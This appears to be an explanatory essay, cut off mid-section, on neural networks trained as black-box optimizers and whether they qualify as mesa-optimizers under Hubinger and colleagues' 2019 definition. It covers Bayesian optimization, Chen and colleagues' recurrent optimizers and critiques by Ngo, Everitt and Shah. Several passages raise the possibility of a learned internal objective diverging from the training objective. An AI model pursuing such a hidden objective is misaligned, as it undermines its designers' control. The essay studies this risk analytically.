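# Internal search or learned heuristics in neural networks trained as black-box optimizers

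## Black-box optimization and the networks trained to do it

Black-box optimization is the task of finding the lowest value of a function by trying inputs and looking at the results, without access to the function's formula or gradients. The task comes up wherever each trial is an experiment or a long simulation. Engineers have used hand-written algorithms for it for decades, and since 2017 researchers have also trained neural networks to do it. These networks quickly optimize functions that never appeared in their training, with their weights frozen.

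Before each trial, the standard hand-written algorithm runs an explicit search, scoring many possible inputs and picking the best. A trained network just outputs the next input. It might be running a similar search in its layers, or it might be applying compressed rules produced by training, and good results are compatible with both. AI safety researchers are particularly interested in the answer because a network that searches internally must score its options by some criterion, which may differ from what its designers trained it for.

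### The problem

In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) give the example of a controller that has to keep a pole hinged on a cart upright while the cart jumps between positions. One number in the controller, a gain, can take any value between −10 and −2. To test a gain, one runs the system for 30 seconds and computes a cost from how far it strayed and how hard the controller pushed, without using the equations of motion.

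The map from gain to cost is a *black-box function*, which means an optimizer can evaluate it at chosen points but cannot see its formula or gradients. Each gain the optimizer tests is a *query*. The queries so far and the values they returned form the *history*.

An engineer tuning a single gain could try every value on a grid. This quickly becomes impractical with more parameters, since ten values for each of six parameters already make a million combinations. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder case, antibody design. Each query is a sequence of amino acids for the part of the antibody that recognizes its target, and the returned value is a noisy estimate of how strongly the antibody binds. There are more possible sequences than atoms in the observable universe, each measurement is slow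 and expensive, and the result doesn't show why a sequence worked.

In symbols, there is a function $f$ on a set of allowed inputs $X$, and the goal is to find

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in X} f(x)$$

with a budget of $T$ queries. The optimizer chooses $x_1$, sees a value $y_1$ (equal to $f(x_1)$, possibly with noise), chooses $x_2$, and so on. This repeated cycle of proposing a point, observing its value and proposing again is the *query loop*. Some of the literature maximizes instead, which changes nothing except the sign.

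The usual measure of success is *regret*, the gap between the best value the optimizer found and the best value available. After $T$ queries it is $\min_{t \le T} f(x_t) - f(x^*)$, so zero is perfect. A stricter version, cumulative regret, adds up the gap at every query: $\sum_t \left[ f(x_t) - f(x^*) \right]$. An optimizer that queries ninety poor but informative points and then hits the exact minimum has zero regret but high cumulative regret.

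The problem is hard because a fixed budget of queries has to serve two purposes. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) describes them as exploitation, which favours points that currently look good, and exploration, which favours points whose value is still uncertain. A query near the best point so far will probably bring a small gain, while one far away will probably bring none but is the only way to find out that the minimum is elsewhere.

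### Bayesian optimization, step by step

The best-known hand-written method for expensive functions is Bayesian optimization. Stenger and colleagues trace it back at least to work by Kushner in 1964, and it is in heavy use now: Google's tuning service Vizier, which employs it, has handled more than 70 million problems. Each turn of the loop has four steps:

1. Fit a *surrogate*, a predictive model of the black-box function, to the history.
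2. From the surrogate, construct an *acquisition function*, a score saying how useful it would be to query any given point next.
3. Search for the point where the acquisition function is highest.
4. Query the real function there, add the result to the history, and go back to step 1.

The surrogate is most often a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x, x')$ says how strongly the values at two points go together. Normally this falls off with distance, at a rate that depends on a number called the length scale. Given the history, the surrogate's prediction at a new point $x$ is a bell curve with mean and variance

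$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ holds the observed values, $K$ holds the kernel value for every pair of past queries (plus the noise variance on its diagonal), and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each past query. The formulas assume a prior mean of zero.

For example, suppose the prior variance is 1 and a single noise-free query returned 2. At a nearby point whose correlation with the query is 0.8, the prediction has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6. At a distant point with correlation 0.1, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.995, close to its prior value of 1. The surrogate therefore predicts a value at every point and measures how uncertain that value is. This requires inverting $K$, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of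 queries.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. *Adaptive Parameter Optimization in Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the definition for maximization. Turned round for minimization, with $f_{\text{best}}$ the lowest value so far, it reads

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(f_{\text{best}} - f(x),\, 0)\right].$$

A result below $f_{\text{best}}$ counts by how much it improves, and a result above it counts as zero, since nobody has to keep a bad point. When the prediction is Gaussian the expectation has an exact formula:

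$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (f_{\text{best}} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{f_{\text{best}} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density.

Suppose the best value so far is 1.0. The surrogate predicts a mean of 1.1 with standard deviation 0.5 for candidate A, and a mean of 0.9 with standard deviation 0.05 for candidate B.

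- For A, $z = -0.2$, and the score is $-0.1 \times 0.421 + 0.5 \times 0.391 \approx 0.153$.
- For B, $z = 2$, and the score is $0.1 \times 0.977 + 0.05 \times 0.054 \approx 0.100$.

The algorithm queries A, although A's predicted value is worse than the best value found so far, 1.0. B has a 98% chance of beating 1.0, but by only about 0.1. A has a 42% chance, but its average gain when it succeeds is about 0.36. The algorithm explores without a separate exploration bonus because its criterion counts improvements over the best value and ignores how far a result falls short.

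In a real problem, the candidates fill a continuous space, so step 3 is itself an optimization problem. It is easier than the original one because, as *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out, the acquisition function is much easier to evaluate and differentiate than the objective. But the acquisition function still has many separate peaks, and Geminiani and Klein (2026) note in *IQS-BO* that finding the highest one often takes dedicated sampling, restarts and numerical optimization. A typical program picks starting points across the space, follows the gradient of the acquisition function uphill from each, and keeps the highest point it reaches. After the objective is evaluated at that point, the program updates the surrogate and repeats the search.

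Bayesian optimization contains one search inside another. The outer search is the query loop, where every comparison requires a real experiment. The inner search can evaluate thousands of candidates without running any experiments because it uses the surrogate. Its candidates, its score and the step that picks the maximum are all explicit in the code.

### The recurrent optimizers of 2017

Chen, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Learn without Gradient Descent by Gradient Descent*, replaced all of this with a neural network. The team, at DeepMind, started from the observation that any black-box optimizer has the form of a loop: propose a query from the current state of knowledge, observe the response, update the state. They then let a recurrent network do both the proposing and the updating. A recurrent network applies the same weights again and again and passes a vector of numbers,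 the hidden state, from each step to the next. The update rule is

$$h_t, x_t = \mathrm{RNN}_\theta(h_{t-1}, x_{t-1}, y_{t-1}).$$

At each step, the network takes the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the last query $x_{t-1}$ and the value $y_{t-1}$ it returned, and outputs a new hidden state and the next query. The weights $\theta$ are the same at every step. The first step has no earlier results to use, so the network receives zeros as input. A given trained network therefore always starts with the same query.

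The code has no surrogate, acquisition function or inner optimizer, so information from older queries can reach the current step only through the network's memory. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of recurrent network. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has gates that control what the hidden state keeps and drops. The differentiable neural computer (DNC) adds an external memory that the network can read from and write to. The DNC performed slightly, but not significantly, better.

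A network with random weights makes useless queries, so everything depends on the training. The result of that training is a *learned optimizer*, a network whose weights make it good at optimizing new functions without any further change to the weights. The process that produces it, *meta-training*, runs over many functions drawn from some distribution. The simplest loss Chen and colleagues considered was the function's value at the last query. They preferred the sum over all queries,

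$$L_{\text{sum}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t)\right],$$

because the last value alone provides one piece of feedback per run, while the sum provides feedback at every step. Minimizing this sum is the same as minimizing expected cumulative regret: the two differ by $T$ times the minimum of $f$, which the weights cannot influence. Chen and colleagues were open about the mismatch with practice, where people usually care about the single best value found, and called cumulative regret a proxy for it. (They also trained networks on losses that reward improvement over the best value so far, and those networks did better.)

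The next problem is how to get from the loss to better weights. Chen and colleagues wrote out the network's run on one training function as a single long computation, with the function itself as part of the chain. The weights determine the query $x_t$, the query determines $f(x_t)$, and that value goes both into the loss and into the network's next input. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla f(x_t) \cdot \frac{dx_t}{d\theta},$$

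averaged over training functions, where the second factor includes every route by which the weights affect $x_t$, earlier values included. An early query that brings no gain itself but leads to a better one later can receive credit in this way. Nothing else in the summed loss encourages exploration, and Chen and colleagues remark that this makes it hard to optimize in practice.

The formula contains $\nabla f$, the gradient of a function that is supposed to be a black box, so the training functions have to be differentiable. Chen and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian process with a fixed length scale, which supplies unlimited smooth random functions and their gradients. The training program generated each function only at the points the network queried, drawing each new value conditional on the earlier ones. The computation this requires grows as $T^3$. If gradients were unavailable even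 in training, a reinforcement learning method such as REINFORCE could estimate them from function values alone.

After training, the weights stay fixed and the network receives only queries and their values, without gradients, as a hand-written black-box optimizer would. The paper's title refers to both levels, since gradient descent trains the optimizer, which then works without it. Training began with runs of 10 queries and gradually lengthened them to 100, the horizon for all the experiments.

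### Results, run times and limits

Chen and colleagues compared the networks with three established packages. Spearmint does Bayesian optimization with Gaussian processes, while TPE and SMAC model the function by other means. The first test used new functions from the training distribution. One version of Spearmint had the same Gaussian process settings that had generated the functions, so its surrogate model was correct. It was among the best methods under most settings, but the networks began to beat it at six input dimensions and above. Chen and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned to exploit more in larger spaces, given the fixed number of steps. Spearmint's standard acquisition function does not depend on how many queries remain, so a trained network could plausibly beat it this way even when Spearmint's model is correct.

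The second test used four standard benchmark functions from outside the training distribution, with two to six inputs: Branin, Goldstein-Price and two versions of Hartmann. All the methods performed similarly, though Spearmint was slightly ahead in low dimensions and the networks found low values faster in higher ones.

The next tests were further from the training data. In a simulated control problem, particles fall through a plane, and the optimizer chooses six numbers that define two repellers, which push the particles through regions of high reward. The networks outperformed all the packages on this problem. They were competitive with the packages at tuning the settings of machine learning models, including a residual network for image classification. A parallel version that ran five evaluations at a time worked about as well as running one at a time.

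The networks were trained only on smooth random functions with one length scale, but what they learned also worked on problems involving falling particles and the training of image classifiers. A memorized list of good query points would be unlikely to transfer this way. Whatever the networks compute, it responds to the returned values in a way that is useful on a wide range of functions.

The methods differed greatly in speed. The table gives the seconds each one took to choose 100 queries, excluding the time to evaluate the function.

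| Benchmark | Inputs | Spearmint | TPE | SMAC | DNC | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branin | 2 | 1,239 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Goldstein-Price | 2 | 1,238 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Hartmann | 3 | 1,524 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Hartmann | 6 | 2,768 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

On Branin, Spearmint took more than 12 seconds per query and the LSTM took a fifth of a millisecond, making the LSTM about 60,000 times faster. Chen and colleagues attribute the speed to the LSTM not having to invert matrices or optimize an acquisition function. This speed matters when the function is so quick to evaluate that the optimizer becomes the bottleneck. It matters little for the residual network, where a single evaluation took at least 16 GPU hours and Spearmint's overhead was trivial by comparison.

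The paper names two main shortcomings. The networks are difficult to train for very long horizons, and the paper recommends using them where the number of steps is known in advance and speed is crucial. Each number of parameters also needs its own network, so an optimizer trained for three parameters cannot be used for four.

*Meta-Learning for Black-box Optimization* (TV, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) introduces a direct successor called RNN-Opt. It trains a recurrent network directly on regret, which can be calculated because the minimum or maximum of each synthetic training function is approximately known. It also rescales the function's values as they arrive, so that the network can handle unfamiliar ranges. With budgets of 10 queries per input dimension, RNN-Opt did better than a network trained on improvement, but it also needs a separate optimizer for each number of inputs.

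### Learned optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Unlike the 2017 networks, most current systems use transformers, which read the whole history at once instead of compressing it into a hidden state. *In-Context Batch Black-box Optimization via Flow Matching* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems into three groups by how much of Bayesian optimization they replace. Some replace only the surrogate and leave the acquisition function and the search for its maximum to ordinary code. Others compute the acquisition score directly, but ordinary code still searches for the maximum. *α-PFN* (2026) does this for scores that otherwise need slow random sampling. End-to-end optimizers learn to choose the query as well. Nguyen and colleagues' system generates queries by sampling from a learned distribution, so it can produce a whole batch at once.

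End-to-end optimizers are the most similar to the 2017 networks, but even some of these compare candidates explicitly. Geminiani and Klein's transformer receives a list of candidates (512 in low dimensions) from a hand-written sampler. In one forward pass, it assigns each candidate a probability of being the best on the list, and the program queries the candidate with the highest probability. Choosing two queries took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for a Gaussian process method. Geminiani and Klein also rebuilt Chen and colleagues' recurrent network, which has no public code, and their transformer outperformed the rebuilt version on problems with three and four inputs.

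Other systems don't need a supplied list. *ZeroShotOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains one transformer with 200 million parameters on the recorded runs of other optimizers, to handle anything from 2 to 20 inputs. It is therefore not restricted to a single dimension, as earlier models were, although Geminiani and Klein still train a separate model for each dimension. The budget is still short, at 50 evaluations. In two dimensions, ZeroShotOpt needs 0.37 seconds per evaluation, while the strongest Bayesian optimizer on the synthetic tests needs 30.6. Some comparison is still visible, because the transformer proposes four queries and a hand-written rule picks one by expected improvement, using the transformer's own predictions. *In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhang, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using a single forward pass to propose the next design, for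 problems with several objectives and varying numbers of inputs.

*In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) describes the general idea as replacing repeated model fitting and acquisition optimization with a learned procedure. This is accurate, but it doesn't specify what kind of procedure training produces. Spearmint chooses each new query by a search, and a programmer can print out the candidates and their scores. The recurrent network of Chen and colleagues chooses each new query with a forward pass, a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions that turns a hidden state, a point and a value into another point. The network's queries can be as good as Spearmint's, which raises the question of how the forward pass computes them.

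## What the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires, and whether it covers these networks

Most discussion of trained models that run their own search starts from the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans, policies or strategies, for those that do well by some objective function "explicitly represented within the system". If gradient descent produces a network that fits this description, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*. The paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the extra optimization happens one level below the training process.

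The definition has four clauses, and ordinary Bayesian optimization satisfies all of them:

- **The search is internal.** The system does the searching with its own computations, as a Bayesian optimization program does when it looks for the peak of its acquisition function.
- **The search runs over a space of candidates.** Here these are all the inputs the program could query next.
- **An objective scores the candidates.** Here the score is expected improvement.
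- **The system explicitly represents the objective.** A programmer can point to the lines of code that compute it.

Spearmint is therefore an optimizer, but it isn't a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote its search and training did not produce it. For the recurrent networks of Chen and colleagues, nobody can check the definition's clauses by reading the code. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. They expected that this and the difficulty of seeing inside neural networks would make it hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer.

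### Structure, not behaviour

According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its outputs. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and found one that works. Similarly, they argue that training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but the classifiers generally do no optimizing themselves.

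The same point applies to black-box optimizers. If someone recorded Spearmint's next query for every possible history, with all numbers rounded, in an impossibly large table, the table would choose the same queries and achieve the same regret just by retrieving entries. Hubinger and colleagues say explicitly that a tabular model can never be a mesa-optimizer. So neither good results nor the name "learned optimizer", which only describes a network's task, shows that the network is an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

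Evan Hubinger defended this choice in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. One reason he gave was that researchers cannot tell from a model's behaviour in training whether it has an internal objective or a collection of heuristics that gives the same outputs, although the two may act very differently in new situations. He gave the example of a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, the model might head for the exit or for the arrow, and researchers could not predict which from its behaviour in training.

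His other reason was about predicting what training will produce. Many networks can fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent has inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to favour some of these networks over others. These biases act on a network's internals, for example by favouring simple algorithms, so estimating how often training yields an optimizer requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

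Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish three objectives. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selected the network. For Chen and colleagues' simplest networks, it was the expected sum of the values a network obtained over a run. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search. Nobody specifies this criterion. Training keeps whichever one happened to give good results, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that it may differ from the base objective in new situations. The *behavioral objective* is the one a system appears to pursue, judging by its actions, so even a bottle cap has the trivial behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

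The black-box function $f$ differs from all three, since it changes with every run. A network that compared several candidates before a query would have to score them by something it could compute, such as an estimate of $f$, rather than by $f$ itself.

A clear behavioral objective doesn't imply a mesa-objective. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, behaved as though it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed on AXRP that it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" that gradient descent had selected because they led to wins. A learned optimizer could also be a collection of heuristics that reliably reaches low values without scoring any alternatives.

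### When optimization is the assigned task

Learned black-box optimizers raise a difficulty that OpenAI Five does not, because their designers gave them the task of optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues describe a *meta-optimizer* as any system whose task is optimization. Their example is a meta-learning system that helps tune gradient descent, and they cite a 2016 network by Andrychowicz and colleagues, a predecessor of Chen and colleagues' networks that takes gradients as input. They accept that one can think of the resulting model as a kind of learned optimizer, but say it isn't the kind their paper is about. They describe mesa-optimization as "task-independent", meaning that it happens whenever a model's internal structure ends up performing optimization because this is useful for the task.

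There are two ways to apply this to a network trained to minimize functions. The *task reading* excludes it:

1. A system whose task is optimization belongs to meta-optimization.
2. Meta-optimization and mesa-optimization are separate categories.
3. Chen and colleagues gave their networks the task of minimizing functions.
4. So these networks are not mesa-optimizers, whatever their layers compute.

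The *structure reading* leaves the question open:

1. Whether a system is an optimizer depends only on the algorithm it runs.
2. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that is itself an optimizer.
3. Chen and colleagues' networks are learned algorithms, since gradient descent found their weights.
4. So they are mesa-optimizers if they search over candidates using an objective they represent, and otherwise they are not.

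On the task reading, what happens inside such a network doesn't affect its classification. It still wouldn't count as an optimizer even if a researcher decoded a complete search procedure from its weights, with candidates, scores and a step that picks the best. On the structure reading, the same discovery would show that the network is an optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about safety if a model optimizes when nobody intended it to, or optimizes for the wrong thing. The first concern can apply even to a network trained to minimize functions. The task reading is understandable, because the people training the network did ask for optimization, but they asked only for queries with low values, not for a search inside the network before each query. If training produced such a search, it would be because the search was useful for the task, which is how Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization.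 The second concern applies in full, since the network's internal score could work well on the training functions and badly on others.

The rest of the 2019 paper mostly supports the structure reading. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues describe two systems whose designers built in planning: TreeQN, which searches a tree of predicted states, and Universal Planning Networks, which plan by gradient descent. They then ask whether training could produce such internal optimization without help from designers. As evidence that it could, they note that recurrent networks have learned optimization algorithms, again citing Andrychowicz and colleagues, along with RL², a reinforcement learning system by Duan and colleagues. So they use the same 2016 network both as an example of what they are setting aside and as evidence that mesa-optimizers are possible.

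This evidence is weaker than it looks under the 2019 paper's own definition, which requires internal search. The 2016 network's behaviour showed that a recurrent network can do the job of an optimizer, but it could have done that job with a fixed rule for turning gradients into updates, without searching over alternatives at any step.

In its discussion of related work, "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes meta-learning as often meta-optimization, but says researchers can also do it through mesa-optimization. Its examples are RL² and a similar system by Wang and colleagues, both recurrent networks that adapt to new tasks with their weights frozen. Wang and colleagues had argued that a network that copes with such varied environments without retraining must implement its own learning procedure. Hubinger and colleagues call this line of research the closest to producing mesa-optimizers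 of any in 2019.

Duan and colleagues trained RL² partly on bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payouts, such as slot machines, sees what each choice pays, and tries to collect as much as possible in total. This is black-box optimization with a short list of allowed inputs, noisy values and cumulative regret as the measure of success. It would be odd to count a network trained on bandit problems as a candidate mesa-optimizer but rule out one that does the same thing over a continuous range of inputs.

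The task reading also conflicts with the claim about structure. Suppose two teams train networks that end up with identical weights. One team trains its network to minimize functions, and the other trains its network to play a game in which each move picks a point and lower function values score higher. On the task reading, only the network trained on the game could be a mesa-optimizer, although both run the same algorithm.

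The glossary of the 2019 paper narrows the exclusion further by defining a meta-optimizer as a system tasked with producing a base optimizer, and a base optimizer as one that searches through *algorithms*. The 2016 network fits the definition of a meta-optimizer well, since it was built to train other networks. The networks of Chen and colleagues choose points, such as the positions of repellers in a simulation. They do something like searching through algorithms only when they tune the settings of a machine learning model, so most of what they do is not meta-optimization under these definitions.

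Hubinger's later explanation on AXRP makes the two categories look even less separate. He described mesa-optimization as the situation where gradient descent becomes a meta-optimizer because the model it is training has developed an optimization procedure. "Meta" and "mesa" then name the upper and lower levels of a single arrangement, so having an optimizer above a network doesn't stop it from being a mesa-optimizer.

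The structure reading therefore fits the definition better, and the exclusion is best read as describing which systems the 2019 paper set out to discuss. A learned black-box optimizer can be a mesa-optimizer, depending on what it computes internally.

One commenter in the forum discussion of the paper takes a different view. When another reader asked whether a mesa-optimizer's search has to be learned, or only its objective, the commenter replied that hard-coding the search gives programmers more control over the objective, whereas in a large recurrent network nobody knows which weights represent it. But they would class learned optimizers like the 2016 network with hard-coded optimization, because the programmers keep track of the function being optimized.

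This is right about $f$, since the training program knows each training function and the user knows which function the network is working on. But the commenter's worry about not being able to find the objective applies equally to any score the network might use to choose between queries, because nobody specified such a score or can read it off the weights. Hubinger and colleagues also use "hard-coded optimization" to mean something different, where designers supply the search, such as a built-in tree search, and the network supplies the objective. Chen and colleagues did the reverse, supplying the function's values and leaving training to find the procedure.

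### Objections to the definition

The structure reading helps only if the definition's clauses have a clear meaning for neural networks. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that they do. He considers the definition a promising start, and prefers definitions based on a system's internal workings to purely behavioural ones. But he thinks it isn't obvious what "doing internal search" means for a model produced by a process like gradient descent. He also objects that the definition does not distinguish local optimizers, such as gradient descent, from planners, such as humans.

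Ngo's objection matters for learned optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer because it searches through possible weights and improves them, even though it works on one candidate at a time and never compares a list of options. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe search more narrowly in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, as considering many plans and picking the best one by some criterion. A recurrent network might begin each step with a rough guess at the next query and improve it from layer to layer. If it used a score to guide the improvements, it would resemble gradient descent and could satisfy the 2019 definition, but it would still fail the narrower one because it never has several candidates to choose from.

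It is also unclear how often a system has to search. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether a person acting on habit is still a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought so. He said people clearly compare strategies for some decisions, though planning every muscle movement would take far too much computation. By that standard, a network that started with a fixed pattern of queries and compared candidates only later in the run would still qualify.

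Ngo also finds the clause about explicit representation difficult, and asks what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. Other commenters expect that capable networks won't divide neatly into an objective and a search procedure that uses it. The division is obvious in a program like Spearmint because programmers wrote the two parts separately, but there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to produce separate parts.

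Even when a program clearly separates its objective from its search, a reader can mistake what the objective is. On AXRP, Filan described to Hubinger a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" finds the minimum. A reader going by the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the one named in the code. The objective depends on how the search uses a quantity, and researchers would need tools that reveal this. If they found a number inside a learned optimizer that tracks how promising a point is, they would still have to show that the network uses the number to choose between points.

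Ngo's alternative treats goal-directed agency as a matter of degree along six dimensions: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A network that chooses six numbers for a simulation could fully meet the 2019 definition and still score very low on several of these dimensions, since it doesn't need to represent itself or take distant effects into account.

*An oversight in risks from learned optimization*, a critical essay posted on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes being an optimizer from being a dangerous one. It argues that the 2019 paper blurs the difference between systems that plan over the state of the whole world and ordinary optimization algorithms, such as simulated annealing, which people routinely and safely use for problems like predicting protein structures. The criticism is partly unfair, because Hubinger and colleagues say that they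 are particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, and that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. But the distinction is useful here, because finding search inside a function minimizer would not make the network a threat. The network would be valuable as a small, safe example of learned optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues use their own planning network in this way, and call it "a mesa-optimizer model organism", after the simple species that biologists study in the laboratory.

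The essay's other argument is a bigger problem for the definition. A network might run an optimization as an intermediate step, and the goal of that step may differ from the network's goal. A learned black-box optimizer could easily do this. Predicting a function well is easier if you know how quickly it varies, which for a Gaussian process means knowing the length scale. Suppose a network internally tried several length scales, kept the one that best explained the history, and then applied a fixed formula to get the next query. It would be searching, with candidates and a score, but the candidates would be hypotheses about the function rather than possible queries.

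Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly cover this case. It allows the search space to contain things "similar" to outputs and plans, which might include length scales. However, they define the mesa-objective as the criterion for selecting between possible *outputs*, and they use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network, not a component. The most natural reading is that this network contains an optimization but doesn't choose its queries by optimization. A report of search inside a black-box optimizer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the network searches over.

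Tom Everitt, who studies how incentives arise in AI agents, questions how much internal search matters and argues that systems without any search also belong in the discussion. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he points out that a tree behaves as if it is maximizing the sunlight on its leaves, and that this description makes good predictions whether or not anything in the tree is searching. He also doubts that knowing a system's mesa-objective leads to better predictions in new situations. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment has a clear internal objective, but if the model is wrong outside the training conditions, knowing the objective does little to predict what the agent will do there.

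One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that the structural description at least indicates where to expect failures, which is wherever the internal evaluation stops connecting properly to the rest of the system. For example, a learned optimizer that chooses queries by predicting the function's values should struggle on functions much rougher than those in training, because its predictions will be poor. The description "it behaves as if it is minimizing the function" gives no reason to expect this failure.

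The two also disagreed about a borderline case, the deep Q-network. It estimates the future score for each available move, and the agent takes the move with the highest estimate. Everitt gave it as an example of a system with no active search, while the co-author thought that taking the highest of several scores might already be a rudimentary form of optimization. Everitt accepted that a network that outputs its moves directly would have been a better example. Learned optimizers differ in the same way. Geminiani and Klein's transformer scores a supplied list of candidates, and the program takes the best, as with a Q-network. The recurrent networks of Chen and colleagues output a single point, so any comparison of candidates would have to happen inside the network.

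Everitt addresses how much the answer matters, but not whether a given network compares candidates. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, addressed what would count as evidence when he responded to a popular forum post about recurrent networks trained on bandit problems. With their weights frozen, these networks tried the different options and then settled on the best one, which the post presented as a learning algorithm emerging spontaneously inside them.

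Shah pointed out that "mesa-optimization" might mean either that a trained policy learns from experience without further gradient descent or that its weights encode a search algorithm. The experiments showed the first, which he thought should surprise nobody. When a player doesn't know which option gives the highest reward, any good policy has to depend on what has happened so far, just as a network playing Pong has to respond to where the ball is. He thought the results provided approximately no evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm.

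The post's author objected that the researchers had interpreted some of their results as signs of look-ahead planning. But those results were also observations of behaviour, and Hubinger agreed with Shah that they were not evidence about the networks' internal structure, so they were not really evidence of mesa-optimization. This is consistent with calling such networks the closest existing thing to mesa-optimizers, as Hubinger did with RL² in the AXRP interview. He added that nobody could look inside RL² well enough to know whether it was searching, and guessed that most systems of the time were not.

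Shah's point applies to the networks of Chen and colleagues. These networks query different regions depending on the values they receive, and they do this well on unseen functions. Any competent method would have to do the same, even one that computed the next query from the history with a fixed formula, without comparing candidates.

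## Search across queries and search within a single step

Fixed formulas of this kind have existed since at least 1953, when the statistician Jack Kiefer introduced golden-section search. It finds the minimum of a function of one variable if the function falls to a single lowest point and then rises. The method searches across queries, but it uses a fixed formula to choose each query and does no search within a single step.

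An optimizer can search in the query loop by evaluating points on the real function. It can also do *within-step search*, where it generates several candidate points before the next query, then scores and compares them without evaluating any of them on the function. Spearmint does both, while golden-section search only searches in the query loop.

### A rule that never scores an untried point

Suppose the minimum lies between 0 and 1. Golden-section search starts by querying 0.382 and 0.618. If the value at 0.382 is lower, the method discards everything above 0.618. If the minimum were in that region, the function would still be falling at 0.618, so its value there would be lower than at 0.382.

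The point 0.382 is now inside a shorter interval, and the spacing puts it exactly where the method needs one of its next two points. Each later round therefore costs only one new query. If the interval runs from $a$ to $b$ and $m$ is the tried point inside it, the next query is the mirror image of $m$:

$$x_{\text{next}} = a + b - m.$$

Here are the first five queries on the function $f(x) = (x - 0.3)^2$.

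| Query | Value returned | Interval that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.382 | 0.0067 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.618 | 0.1011 | 0 to 0.618 |
| 0.236 | 0.0041 | 0 to 0.382 |
| 0.146 | 0.0237 | 0.146 to 0.382 |
| 0.292 | 0.0001 | 0.236 to 0.382 |

Each comparison leaves 61.8% of the interval. Ten queries allow nine comparisons, which narrow the interval containing the minimum to about 1.3% of its original length ($0.618^9 \approx 0.013$).

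The whole run is a search, but the rule does no searching between two queries. It only compares two values that the function has already returned, drops part of the interval, and does one addition and one subtraction. It never has a second candidate for the next query or estimates the value at a point it hasn't tried.

A recurrent network like Chen and colleagues' could run this rule with four numbers in its hidden state: $a$, $b$, $m$ and the value at $m$. From the outside, it would look like a capable optimizer on functions with a single valley, even though it did no search within a step.

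A Bayesian optimization program given the same first three results would do far more work before its next query, scoring perhaps thousands of untried points between 0 and 1. But it can handle functions with several valleys, where golden-section search may discard the part of the interval that contains the lowest one.

Some methods fall in between, such as successive parabolic interpolation, which fits a parabola through three tried points and uses a short formula to find its lowest point, which it queries next. After the first three queries in the table, it would go straight to the minimum at 0.3, because the function is itself a parabola. This method has a surrogate but produces only one candidate at each step. So even if researchers found a model of the function inside a learned optimizer, they would still need to find out whether the network uses it to compare points.

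### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, argued that "optimizer" covers two quite different things.

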